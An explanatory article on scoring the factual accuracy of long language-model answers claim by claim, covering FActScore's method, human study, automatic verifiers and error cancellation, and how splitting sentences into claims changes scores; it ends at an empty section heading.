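# FActScore, MedScore and the claim-by-claim scoring of factual accuracy

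## Why long answers are scored claim by claim

Claim-by-claim scoring, also called decompose-then-verify, measures the factual accuracy of long texts written by language models. An evaluator splits a text into short statements, checks each one against a trusted source, and reports the share that pass. Most later work builds on the version in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which checked biographies against Wikipedia. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to answers to patients' health questions. Related systems check clinical notes against the patient's own record.

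### What simpler scores miss

A short factual question usually has one answer that a grader can mark right or wrong, but a long answer can be right in some parts and wrong in others. The biographies that Min and colleagues collected from three commercial systems averaged 26 to 41 separate pieces of information, depending on the system. ChatGPT put about 4.4 pieces in each sentence, and 40% of its sentences mixed information that Wikipedia supported with information that it did not.

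A grader who has to give a long answer a single label can fail it for any error. Min and colleagues illustrate the problem with two generated biographies that both get zero under this rule, although two thirds of the statements are supported in one and only a tenth in the other. The grader can instead add a middle label, "partly supported", but then people disagree about which answers should get it.

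Older automatic scores such as BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, count the words and short runs of words that a text shares with a reference text. ROUGE-L, a common variant, measures the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) criticises these scores for needing a reference text and for barely changing when a small edit makes a sentence false but the rest of the wording still matches. The need for a reference rules them out for much of medicine because, as Huang and colleagues point out, an open-ended health question has no gold answer to compare with.

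Radiology reports do have references, and they show clearly how insensitive these metrics are to small changes. If "irregularly marginated 3-cm mass in the lingula" is changed to an 8-cm mass, six of the seven words stay the same, although the patient's treatment may change completely. Rewriting "new left retrocardiac opacity" as "new opacity behind the heart on the left side" keeps the meaning, but only three of the nine words in the new version come from the old one. Both examples come from *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which built 400 pairs of original and altered reports and had clinicians check them. Reports with a clinically serious error averaged 87.9 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, and reports with a harmless difference averaged 66.0. On BLEU the averages were 78.5 and 41.9. A useful metric would give the opposite order. The gap is this large partly because the researchers deliberately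 kept more of the surrounding text in the pairs with serious errors. Still, a score that changes this much with the surrounding text is measuring shared wording.

Multiple-choice examinations avoid the problem of wording, but language models do very well on them partly because the answer options help. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models on 2,576 medical examination questions, with and without the answer options. Without them, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost about 24 points or more, and the two models specialised for medicine lost the most. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller drop, from 76.9% to 57.0%, across seven models and 1,035 diagnostic cases. The 57.0% may be too high. Where simple rules could not score a free-text diagnosis, a language model that did not see the answer key matched it to one of the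 original options, and the researchers compared that option with the correct answer. Two physicians who rechecked a sample confirmed only 68.7% of the matches the model had accepted.

These experiments show that examination scores overstate what models can produce unaided. But even without answer options, the grader checks only the final answer to each question. A chatbot's reply to a patient also contains explanations, dosages, warnings and advice, and an examination score doesn't measure errors in those.

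### Where the method came from

Scoring small units of content is older than chatbots. In the early 2000s the Document Understanding Conference, a forum for comparing summarisation systems, had judges compare each summary with a single reference summary written by a person. For each unit of the reference, the judges estimated what percentage of its meaning the summary expressed. These estimates were unreliable. Judges agreed with their own earlier judgments only 82% of the time, and some human summaries scored as low as 0.1 while some machine summaries reached 0.5.

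Nenkova and Passonneau's *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004) starts from the observation that no single best summary exists. In their Pyramid method, several people summarise the same documents, and annotators look for content that recurs across the summaries in different words. Each recurring piece of content is a "summary content unit", at most a clause long, and its weight is the number of summaries that include it. In one example, four summaries of news about the Lockerbie bombing all say that two Libyans were officially accused of it, so that unit has a weight of 4. Three of the four also include the 1991 date of the indictment, which is a unit of weight 3. A new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible with the same number of units. A summary with just these two units would score 7/8 if there were another unit of weight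 4, because the highest possible total for two units would then be 8.

Finding summary content units by hand takes a lot of work, and *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) describes later attempts to automate it. Min and colleagues define their "atomic fact" as similar to a summary content unit, but they take these facts from the text under evaluation, instead of from human references as Nenkova and Passonneau did, and they count every fact equally.

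The checking step came from research on fact verification. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write 185,445 claims, each about a single fact, by extracting and altering information from Wikipedia. Other annotators then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The baseline program found relevant articles, picked sentences from them (the hardest step) and judged the claim against those sentences. It labelled 50.9% of claims correctly, or 31.9% when it also had to produce the right evidence.

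Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, applied the task to science with SciFact, a set of 1,409 claims checked against 5,183 research abstracts. They required each claim to be an "atomic verifiable statement" about one aspect of one thing. So a sentence saying that coronavirus droplets can travel six feet and stay in the air for three hours has to become two claims.

FEVER and SciFact both began with isolated claims that people had written. To score a chatbot's answer, an evaluator must first extract the claims from running text and later combine the verdicts on them into one score.

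### The four steps on a small example

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) outlines the now standard method of splitting the text into claims, retrieving evidence for each, judging each claim against its evidence, and combining the verdicts.

Suppose a woman who is seven months pregnant asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache. It replies: "Ibuprofen relieves pain and reduces fever. It can irritate the stomach lining, is sold without a prescription in many countries, and is safe throughout pregnancy." The last claim is false. Doctors advise against ibuprofen in late pregnancy because it can harm the baby's kidneys and circulation. The model that wrote the reply being scored is called the *subject model*.

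To split the reply, a second language model or a person rewrites it as a list of *claims*, short statements that each carry one piece of information and that a reader can check separately. The reply's two sentences yield five claims. The rewriter has to replace "it" with "ibuprofen" so that a reader knows what each claim is about.

The evaluator has chosen a *reference corpus*, the text treated as the authority, which here is a collection of official drug leaflets. For each claim, a search step called *retrieval* picks out the few passages most likely to be relevant.

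**Judge.** A *verifier*, again a model or a person, reads each claim beside its passages and decides whether they support it.

| Claim | What the retrieved passage states | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen relieves pain. | Ibuprofen is a painkiller. | Supported |
| Ibuprofen reduces fever. | It lowers a high temperature. | Supported |
| Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining. | Side effects include stomach irritation. | Supported |
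| Ibuprofen is sold without a prescription in many countries. | Pharmacies in many countries sell low doses over the counter. | Supported |
| Ibuprofen is safe throughout pregnancy. | Do not take ibuprofen in late pregnancy. | Not supported |

Four of the five claims have support, so the aggregate score is 4/5. A grader working sentence by sentence would pass the first sentence and fail the second, for a score of 1/2, and would treat the two correct statements in the second sentence as errors. A grader with one label for the whole reply would give it zero. The list of verdicts also shows where the error is, which neither coarser score does.

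The result, 4/5, is the reply's *factual precision*, the share of its claims that the reference corpus supports. Computing *factual recall* takes a second list, of the facts the reply should contain. Recall is the share of those facts that it does contain. A pharmacist might decide that a good reply to this woman needs four facts: ibuprofen relieves pain, she should avoid it this late in pregnancy, paracetamol is the usual alternative, and a severe headache at this stage needs prompt medical attention. The reply contains only the first, so its recall is 1/4.

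Deleting the false statement about pregnancy raises precision to 4/4, but recall stays at 1/4 and the woman still has no answer to her question. FActScore measures only precision, and Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* that most later work on long answers does too.

### Supported, true and good

It is tempting to read 4/5 as "80% true" or even "80% good". Neither reading follows.

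A claim is supported or unsupported relative to a particular corpus. Min and colleagues chose this measure over a "single global truth" because they thought truthfulness should depend on a source that the text's users trust. The choice makes the task manageable, but a true claim can count as unsupported if the corpus omits it. If the drug leaflets in the example did not mention where ibuprofen is sold, the fourth claim would count as unsupported and the score would drop to 3/5.

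Thorne and colleagues kept a separate label for claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. Their guidelines give the example "Shakira is Canadian". A sentence calling her a Colombian singer does not refute this claim, because people can hold two citizenships, so annotators were to record that the evidence was insufficient. FActScore's verifier has no such option. It labels a claim "not supported" whether the corpus contradicts it or lacks the information to settle it.

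Conversely, a claim can be supported and still be false, because scientific sources disagree and go out of date. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Wadden and colleagues' system looked for evidence on the claim that the drug combination lopinavir/ritonavir had shown favourable results against coronavirus. It found one paper that supported the claim and another that reported the treatment had failed. An evaluator whose corpus held only the first paper would have marked the claim as supported. Wadden and colleagues therefore labelled pairs of claims and abstracts rather than labelling claims as true or false overall, which they write would take a systematic review by a team of experts. *Scientific Fact-Checking* (2023), a survey of the field, adds that new research can invalidate earlier evidence, so a verdict can become outdated even when the verifier made no mistake. *FActScore* excludes debatable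 facts and corpora whose texts often conflict. Neither is much of a problem for biographies, but that is much less clear for medicine.

An answer can be bad even when every claim in it is true. The FActScore paper includes a short, almost entirely accurate biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. In medical advice, omissions appear to cause most of the harm. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical search tools on cases drawn from real consultations between doctors and specialists. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Recall was worse than precision for nearly every model. The study scored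 recommended actions, such as ordering a test, rather than factual claims, so its figures do not translate directly into claim scores. But a verifier that checks only the claims in an answer would not detect a missing action.

*IatroBench* (2026) also found more harm, on average, from what answers left out than from what they stated. Across six models, average harm from omissions ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 on the benchmark's scale, while average harm from statements never exceeded 0.61. This evidence is weaker because an Opus model from Anthropic graded the answers and an Opus model was also among the six.

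Adding a recall score would catch many of these omissions, but Chen and colleagues doubt that it would be enough, because precision and recall both treat an answer as a list of independent facts. Some questions, such as which dishes use a certain ingredient, have an open-ended set of good answers, so two replies can be equally good without sharing any items. Other questions ask for steps in a particular order, and checking each step separately will not detect correct steps given in the wrong order.

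## FActScore: definition, human study and automatic version

### The formula and its assumptions

For a single text y, FActScore is its factual precision:

f(y) = (claims in y that the reference corpus supports) / (all claims in y)

A subject model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers, excluding those it declines.

FActScore is averaged over texts, so a short text counts as much as a long one. Suppose a model writes two biographies, one with 9 of 10 claims supported and the other with 20 of 40. Its FActScore is the mean of 90% and 50%, or 70%, although only 29 of the 50 claims (58%) are supported. If the model had declined the second prompt, it would have scored 90%. Min and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the share of prompts declined and the average number of claims per answer. The software that Min (2023) released with the paper also lowers the scores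 of very short texts by default.

The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the corpus supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the corpus contains no contradictions. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come reasonably close to meeting the assumptions, although the study's data still contain exceptions.

Some claims are open to dispute even in biographies. One is "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor". Wikipedia's article on him is titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)", and many people credit him with the metal detector, but Alexander Graham Bell had built one decades earlier and Fischer turned it into a product. It is also debatable whether the actor Chadwick Boseman was a producer, given that he produced one music video. Min and colleagues attributed about 70% of the disagreements between two annotators to questions of this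 sort and 21% to mistakes. Medical advice contains many such claims. For example, a leaflet that lists a side effect in one patient in a hundred may or may not support the statement that a drug is "well tolerated".

Weighting every claim equally is convenient, but it fails when some errors have worse consequences than others. In the ibuprofen reply, the claim about buying the drug without a prescription counted as much as the false claim about pregnancy. Splitting the text into claims can also count the same information several times. In a worked example from Min and colleagues' splitting prompt, five of the eight claims about the astronaut Michael Collins repeat one statement with more detail each time: he became an astronaut, one of the third group of astronauts, one of the third group selected, selected by NASA, and selected by NASA in 1963. A biography with the wrong year would still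 get four of those five right.

Wikipedia occasionally contradicts itself. Its article on Tim Fischer, an Australian ambassador to the Holy See, gave the start of his term as 2009 in the text and 2008 in a table. Such inconsistencies caused only 5% of the annotators' disagreements. Conflicts are much more common in research literature, such as the one between the two papers on lopinavir/ritonavir.

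### The human study

Min and colleagues first computed the score by hand. They picked 183 people from the Wikidata database who also had Wikipedia articles. To cover both famous and obscure people, they sorted candidates into five levels of prominence and four world regions, and drew evenly from the 20 groups. They measured prominence by the larger of two counts, mentions of the person in Wikipedia and views of their page, with levels ranging from under 100 to over 100,000. Obscure people probably make up a far larger share of this sample than of the people users ask about, so the scores don't measure performance on everyday questions.

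Three systems from 2022–23 received the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by a person's name. InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both from OpenAI, answered without a search engine, while PerplexityAI combined a language model with one. InstructGPT then split every biography into claims, and human annotators corrected the result, splitting claims further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%.

A second group of annotators, freelancers with fact-checking experience who had passed a two-hour test, compared each claim with English Wikipedia. They could follow links to any page, but they could not use other sources or their own knowledge. The work cost about $4 per biography. Each claim received one of three labels:

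- **Supported** meant that Wikipedia showed the claim to be correct.
- **Not-supported** covered claims that Wikipedia contradicted and claims on which it had no evidence.
- **Irrelevant** marked claims that no longer belonged in the biography, whether or not they were true.

The instructions required annotators to mark half-truths as Not-supported. This applied, for example, if a biography stated that Liz Taylor and Richard Burton divorced without adding that they later remarried.

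Most irrelevant claims in the InstructGPT and ChatGPT biographies depended on an earlier error. For example, one biography of the singer Ylona Garcia wrongly listed *Maalaala Mo Kaya* among her television appearances. The claim that she appeared in it was Not-supported, and the claim that it is a TV show was Irrelevant. PerplexityAI also copied material about the wrong subject from its search results. In a biography of John Estes, for example, one sentence described the actor William Estes, and all four of its claims were Irrelevant.

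Two annotators independently labelled 10% of the data and agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. These percentages do not correct for chance, which matters most for PerplexityAI because so many of its claims were supported. Two people assigning labels at random in PerplexityAI's proportions would agree about 55% of the time, well below the observed 88%.

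| System | Supported | Not-supported | Irrelevant | Declined to answer | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | **42.5%** |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | **58.3%** |
| PerplexityAI | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | **71.5%** |

The FActScore in the last column is the supported share divided by everything except the declined prompts. Irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, so they lower the score just as unsupported claims do. Leaving them out would raise the three scores to roughly 49%, 65% and 85%. PerplexityAI would gain the most because more than half of its failed claims were irrelevant rather than unsupported.

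Scores were lower for more obscure people. ChatGPT scored 80% for the most prominent people and 16% for the least prominent. PerplexityAI uses search, but its score still fell by half. Obscure people have less detailed Wikipedia articles, which could make true claims look unsupported, but a small check of claims against the wider web suggested that this explains only a little of the drop.

All three systems also did worse towards the end of a biography. Min and colleagues say this is probably because biographies open with facts such as nationality and profession, which occur often in training data, and because an early mistake can lead to further mistakes. A test with short answers would miss both effects.

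PerplexityAI's 71.5% surprised the researchers, because a system that copied the right Wikipedia page would score 100%. They examined 30 of its unsupported claims. In 13, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the claim, often over one detail. For example, the baseball player Eric Hacker had been his league's pitcher of the week, but PerplexityAI's biography called him pitcher of the year. A reader could reject seven more only by reading a whole page and finding no mention of them, as when a film was missing from an actor's list of credits. Five were subjective statements, many of them copied from quotations in Wikipedia. Three were annotators' mistakes, so the human scores contain errors too. PerplexityAI's citations did not help to identify unsupported sentences, because it gave citations for 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones.

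### The automatic version

Checking a few thousand biographies by hand is expensive at $4 each, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version that replaces the annotators at each step. A program cuts the biography into sentences, and InstructGPT splits each sentence into claims, guided by worked examples. For each claim, a search program finds the five closest passages on the person's Wikipedia page, each up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. A verifier then decides whether the claim is supported. Min and colleagues put the running cost at about $1 per 100 sentences, or roughly eight cents for a typical ChatGPT biography.

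Min and colleagues tried four ways of reaching the verdict:

- **No passages.** The verifier sees only the claim and the question "True or False?", and has to answer from memory.
- **Passages.** The verifier sees the retrieved passages before the claim and the question.
- **Masked words.** A separate model hides each word of the claim in turn and estimates how probable the hidden word is, by comparing the gap with phrases in the corpus. The claim passes if the average probability is above a threshold.
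- **Passages plus masked words.** The claim passes only if the second and third methods both accept it.

The masked-word method guards against errors that come from a verifier's learned associations. When a biography called the architect Samuel Oboh Nigerian, a verifier with the right passages still accepted the claim, apparently because names like his often occur with that nationality. The masked-word model rejected it because a passage described Oboh as a Canadian architect.

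The verifiers were ChatGPT and Inst-LLaMA, a small open language model from Meta's LLaMA family with extra training to follow instructions. The table gives each method's estimated score and, in brackets, its difference from the human score. *FActScore* calls the absolute value of this difference the *error rate*.

| Method | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
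| Inst-LLaMA, no passages | 49.6 (+7.1) | 50.5 (−7.8) | 36.8 (−34.7) |
| Inst-LLaMA, passages | 56.6 (+14.1) | 75.4 (+17.1) | 71.6 (+0.1) |
| Masked words alone | 57.3 (+14.8) | 72.0 (+13.7) | 72.9 (+1.4) |
| Inst-LLaMA, passages plus masked words | 41.1 (−1.4) | 58.7 (+0.4) | 61.6 (−9.9) |
| ChatGPT, no passages | 82.1 (+39.6) | 90.1 (+31.8) | 74.8 (+3.3) |
| ChatGPT, passages | 47.6 (+5.1) | 65.1 (+6.8) | 72.3 (+0.8) |
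| ChatGPT, passages plus masked words | 37.3 (−5.2) | 53.6 (−4.7) | 62.8 (−8.7) |

Verifiers need the passages to estimate scores accurately. Without them, ChatGPT overestimated InstructGPT's score by almost 40 points, and Inst-LLaMA ranked PerplexityAI last when it should have been first. Even with the passages, a single method could overestimate a score by 17 points.

The paper's abstract gives an error rate of under 2%, but this holds only if one picks the best method separately for each subject model. Inst-LLaMA with both tests was within 2 points of the human score for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but almost 10 points too low for PerplexityAI. ChatGPT with passages was within 1 point for PerplexityAI but 5 to 7 points too high for the other two. No method in the table stays under 2 points for all three. Someone scoring a new model has no human labels to show which method fits it, so they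 must choose one in advance, and the error could be up to about 10 points even if they choose one of the two recommended methods. Min and colleagues advise running both and reporting how closely their results correlate.

### How wrong verdicts can give the right score

A simple baseline in the same paper shows a problem with the error rate. A verifier that labels claims by tossing a coin gives every model a score of 50%. Human annotators gave InstructGPT 42.5%, so the coin's error rate for that model is 7.5 points. Inst-LLaMA with passages had a higher error rate for the same model, 14.1 points, although its verdicts on individual claims were much better than the coin's.

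The reason is that mistakes in opposite directions cancel. A verifier can wrongly accept an unsupported claim, which raises the score, or wrongly reject a supported one, which lowers it. For any set of claims,

estimated score − human score = (wrong acceptances − wrong rejections) / all claims

share of wrong verdicts = (wrong acceptances + wrong rejections) / all claims

In a hypothetical set of 100 claims, the corpus supports 60. Verifier A labels all 60 as supported, but also labels 20 of the 40 unsupported claims as supported. Verifier B labels 15 supported claims as unsupported and 15 unsupported claims as supported.

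| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims accepted | 60 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Estimated score (human score: 60%) | 80% | 60% |
| Error rate | 20 points | 0 points |
| Correct verdicts | 80% | 70% |
| F1 on unsupported claims | 0.67 | 0.63 |

B gets the overall score exactly right with 30 wrong verdicts, while A is 20 points off with only 20.

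The last row gives *F1*, the measure that Min and colleagues use for individual verdicts. P is the share of rejected claims that are unsupported, and R is the share of unsupported claims that the verifier rejects. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either share is low. All of A's 20 rejections are correct, but they cover only half of the 40 unsupported claims, so P is 1, R is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. B rejects 40 claims and is right about 25 of them, so P, R and F1 are all 0.625.

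The real verifiers behaved much like A and B. On a scale of 0 to 100, ChatGPT with passages had F1 scores of 87.5, 80.2 and 65.8 for the three subject models, against 83.2, 70.5 and 53.3 for Inst-LLaMA with both tests. ChatGPT gave better verdicts on every model, but its overall scores were less accurate for two of them because most of its mistakes were wrong acceptances, often when the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence. Inst-LLaMA with passages had the smallest error rate in the table, 0.1 points on PerplexityAI's biographies, but its F1 there was only 51.1. A verifier gets an F1 of about 50 if it misses half of the unsupported claims and half of its rejections are mistaken.

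How far the verifier's errors cancel out also depends on how accurate the subject model is. Verifier B accepts 75% of supported claims and 37.5% of unsupported ones. If these rates hold for a text with 90 supported claims out of 100, it will accept about 71 claims and underestimate the score by 19 points. For a text with 30 supported claims out of 100, it will accept about 49 and overestimate the score by 19 points. The measured gap between the two texts would be about 22 points, although the true gap is 60.

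Later tests with other verifiers show this kind of shrinkage. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt the method with freely available models and tried four of them as verifiers on the original human-checked claims. Google's Gemma gave the three systems 48.8%, 60.0% and 67.3%. It scored the weakest system, InstructGPT, too high and the strongest, PerplexityAI, too low, which reduced the 29-point gap between them to less than 19. With Qwen as the verifier, the gap was under 10 points, because its score was almost exact for InstructGPT, at 42.8%, but 19 points too low for PerplexityAI. Both verifiers ranked the three systems correctly. So a low error rate on one subject model is weak evidence that the verifier will score a more accurate model correctly.

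A laboratory comparing the accuracy of two models can tolerate many wrong verdicts if they affect both models alike, but someone correcting the errors in a particular answer needs the individual verdicts to be right. Min and colleagues tested such corrections using human verdicts. They had ChatGPT correct sentences from biographies it had written, gave it Wikipedia passages to work from, and compared the words it added with those a human editor had added. The match was 16.8 out of 100 without the verdicts and 28.3 with them. Verdicts from an automatic checker with an F1 near 50 would presumably help much less.

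### The 2023 comparison of models

Min and colleagues used the automatic version to score twelve language models and a set of human-written biographies on 500 new people. Checking all 6,500 texts by hand would have cost $26,000. The table shows results for six of the models from both recommended methods and from Lage and Ostermann's rebuilt version, which used the open model Olmo to split the texts into claims and Gemma to judge them.

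| Model | Prompts answered | Claims per answer | ChatGPT, passages | Inst-LLaMA, passages plus masked words | Lage and Ostermann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.2% | 60.8 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 50.1 |
| ChatGPT | 84.2% | 37.0 | 71.6 | 60.4 | 46.5 |
| Alpaca 65B | 100.0% | 17.1 | 55.6 | 46.3 | 37.1 |
| InstructGPT | 99.8% | 27.7 | 52.8 | 41.7 | 35.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 91.0% | 45.6 | 38.9 | 36.9 | 29.1 |
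| StableLM 7B | 66.6% | 38.0 | 17.3 | 16.3 | 9.2 |

OpenAI's commercial models scored higher than most of the open ones, and larger models scored higher than smaller ones in the same family. With ChatGPT as the verifier, the three sizes of Alpaca, a model built on LLaMA, scored 39.7, 47.7 and 55.6, from smallest to largest. All of these models are now obsolete, and the comparison is mainly useful for what it shows about the measurement.

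The choice of method hardly affects the order of the models, but it does affect their scores. The two recommended methods correlate at 0.99, and Lage and Ostermann also found correlations above 0.99 with each of them. Only models with close scores, such as GPT-4 and ChatGPT, change places. However, the same GPT-4 biographies score 73%, 60% or 50% depending on the method used to split and check them. The correlation can still be 0.99 because it ignores any constant shift or stretching of the scale. A statement such as "GPT-4 has a FActScore of 73%" is therefore incomplete unless it names the method.

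The two extra numbers that Min and colleagues recommend also affect how the models compare. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had nearly the same precision, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT 37, so GPT-4 gave far more supported information. Alpaca 65B had higher precision than InstructGPT, but its biographies were over a third shorter.

Min and colleagues also concluded that every model was substantially less accurate than human writers. That comparison favours the humans, because the human-written biographies were almost guaranteed a high score. They came from DBpedia, a database that takes its text from Wikipedia, and the verifier checked them against Wikipedia.

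The paper reports one small trial outside biography. Min and colleagues wrote ten prompts asking ChatGPT to summarise papers on language technology, and used the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, as the reference corpus. They judged 66.2% of the content to be supported, while the automatic version estimated 73.6%, which was 7.4 points too high. They took this as a sign that the method could work elsewhere, and called for larger studies. Ten summaries labelled by the method's designers cannot establish much more than that the software runs on another corpus.

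### Newer models on the same prompts

AI companies still use the biography prompts but score the biographies differently. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model listed the claims in each biography that were relevant to the prompt, checked them on the web in batches of ten, and marked each as true, false or unsure. OpenAI reported the share of claims with errors, so lower numbers are better.

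Without web access, the reasoning version of GPT-5 made errors in 3.7% of its claims, compared with 5.6% for the older GPT-4o and 24.2% for o3, according to a chart in the card, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. With web access, the rates were 1.0% for GPT-5 and 5.7% for o3, according to the companion chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The charts do not give the number of claims per biography or the share of prompts declined, so it is unclear how much of the difference between models comes from writing less or declining more.

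GPT-5's 3.7% does not translate into a FActScore of 96.3% comparable to GPT-4's 73.1%. A true claim that is missing from Wikipedia fails under the 2023 method but can pass when the verifier searches the web. OpenAI's procedure also removes irrelevant claims before counting, and in the human study those claims alone lowered PerplexityAI's score by about 14 points. The new verifier's reliability on biographies is also uncertain. OpenAI compared a similar web-connected grader with human judges on ordinary ChatGPT conversations and found 75% agreement. Its staff reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch real errors that the humans had missed.

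xAI ran the same 500 prompts for the release of xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), with web search switched on, and also reported an error rate. VentureBeat gave the figures as 2.97% for the new model and 9.89% for its predecessor. These runs are about a year old or more, and no score for the leading models of late 2026 under the original Wikipedia-based procedure appears to have been published.

Research papers still use the name, sometimes for quite different tests. *It's All Training* (2026) asks models about the subjects of Wikipedia articles, which need not be people, and lets the verifier answer "inconclusive". Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, introduce FactScore-STEM-Geo, a set of 400 questions on physics, chemistry, biology and geography. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) keeps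 the biographies but tells the model to include only facts it is confident about and to prefer short sentences with one fact each. A model that follows those instructions will leave out doubtful claims, which should raise its precision without any gain in knowledge.

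## Splitting an answer into checkable claims

A claim-by-claim score depends on how the evaluator divides the answer into claims. In FActScore and many later systems, a language model (the splitter) does this one sentence at a time, using a short instruction and some worked examples. FActScore's instruction is "Please breakdown the following sentence into independent facts". FActScore uses the same seven examples every time and adds an eighth that resembles the sentence being split. The splitter lists the claims in the style of the examples, a step that research papers call *decomposition*.

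The examples influence the list more than the instruction does. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) combined the same examples with two different instructions and got identical claims for a sentence about the mathematician John Nash. Using one fixed example instead of seven also made little difference. But when they rewrote the examples to split sentences more finely, the average number of claims per biography rose from about 33 to 43.5.

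### One sentence, three scores

Wanner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented sentence: "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was a mathematician and philosopher, but he was English and was not a food critic. The coarse and fine splits below are theirs, and the middle one is another possibility.

| Split | Claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
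| Coarse | He was a French mathematician. He was a philosopher and food critic. | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| Middle | He was a French mathematician. He was a philosopher. He was a food critic. | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Fine | He was a mathematician. He was French. He was a philosopher. He was a food critic. | 2 of 4 | 50% |

The finer splits score higher here because they separate true words from the false ones next to them. Finer splitting can also lower a score if it breaks a false statement into more pieces than the true statements around it, because the share of unsupported claims then goes up.

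Scoring claims instead of whole sentences makes a large difference in real texts. Bouchard and colleagues graded biographies written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both ways and found support for 72.3% of the claims but only 46.2% of the sentences. Part of that gap exists because they excluded subjective claims but kept every sentence.

The differences among methods that split sentences into claims are smaller and less predictable. Wanner and colleagues ran six splitters with the same verifier on the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected from 12 models.

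| Splitter | Claims per biography | Claims that the source sentence supports | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with Wanner and colleagues' finer examples | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% |
| Prompt from a 2023 study by Chen and others | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9% |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| Grammatical analysis, reworded by a language model | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% |
| Prompt plus grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8% |
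| Prompt from WiCE, a fact-checking dataset | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% |

Most of the 11-point range comes from one poor splitter, which is based on grammatical analysis. It produced claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" and turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil". Without it, the scores lie within 2.3 points of each other. The finest and coarsest splits tie at 33.0% overall, but their scores differ for individual subject models. GPT-4 scored 51.1% with the finest split and 54.8% with the coarsest, while the small model Alpaca 7B scored higher with the finest. The grammatical method also moved GPT-4 from first place to third.

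The third column of the table is *DecompScore*, which Wanner and colleagues proposed to measure the splitter itself. It uses FActScore's checking procedure, but the verifier compares each claim with the sentence it came from instead of with Wikipedia. DecompScore is the average number of supported claims per text. A splitter scores well if it produces many claims and few of them are unsupported.

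Wanner and colleagues' own splitter did best by a wide margin. They based its examples on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism and a related theory of meaning, under which each claim should give one property of a thing or one relation between two things. Even this splitter did not separate the date in a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death into day, month and year, or produce the plain claim that Hitchcock had died.

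DecompScore is a count, so padding also raises it. A splitter that wrote every good claim twice would double its score. Nobody knows how many claims a given biography should yield, so a higher count is good evidence of a better split only if someone also reads the claims.

A more practical recommendation from the same study is to discard any claim that the source sentence does not support, so that claims added by the splitter do not count against the subject model. With FActScore's prompt, this filter raised the average score from 35.3% to 38.0%. ChatGPT's score rose by almost 8 points. Some of that rise is probably due to refusals in the data, such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information", which the splitters had also turned into claims.

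### Small claims lose context, large claims mix true and false

Splitting an answer into claims can remove context needed to check them. If a biography mentions an actress's first film and then says that she appeared in it with her sister, a fine split could produce the claim "She appeared in it", which no one can check without the rest of the text. Even a claim that names its subject may be ambiguous. The Swedish footballer Ann Jansson shares her name with other people, so a verifier might accept a claim about her based on an article about someone else. In medical text, the missing words are often a condition. "Ibuprofen is safe for most adults at low doses" could become "Ibuprofen is safe", which is a different claim.

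Larger claims keep these details, but one wrong detail makes the whole claim fail, and the verdict doesn't show which detail is wrong. Since 2024, researchers have tried to avoid this trade-off by adding context to small claims, extracting claims more selectively, giving claims an internal structure, and training models to do the splitting.

### Adding context back

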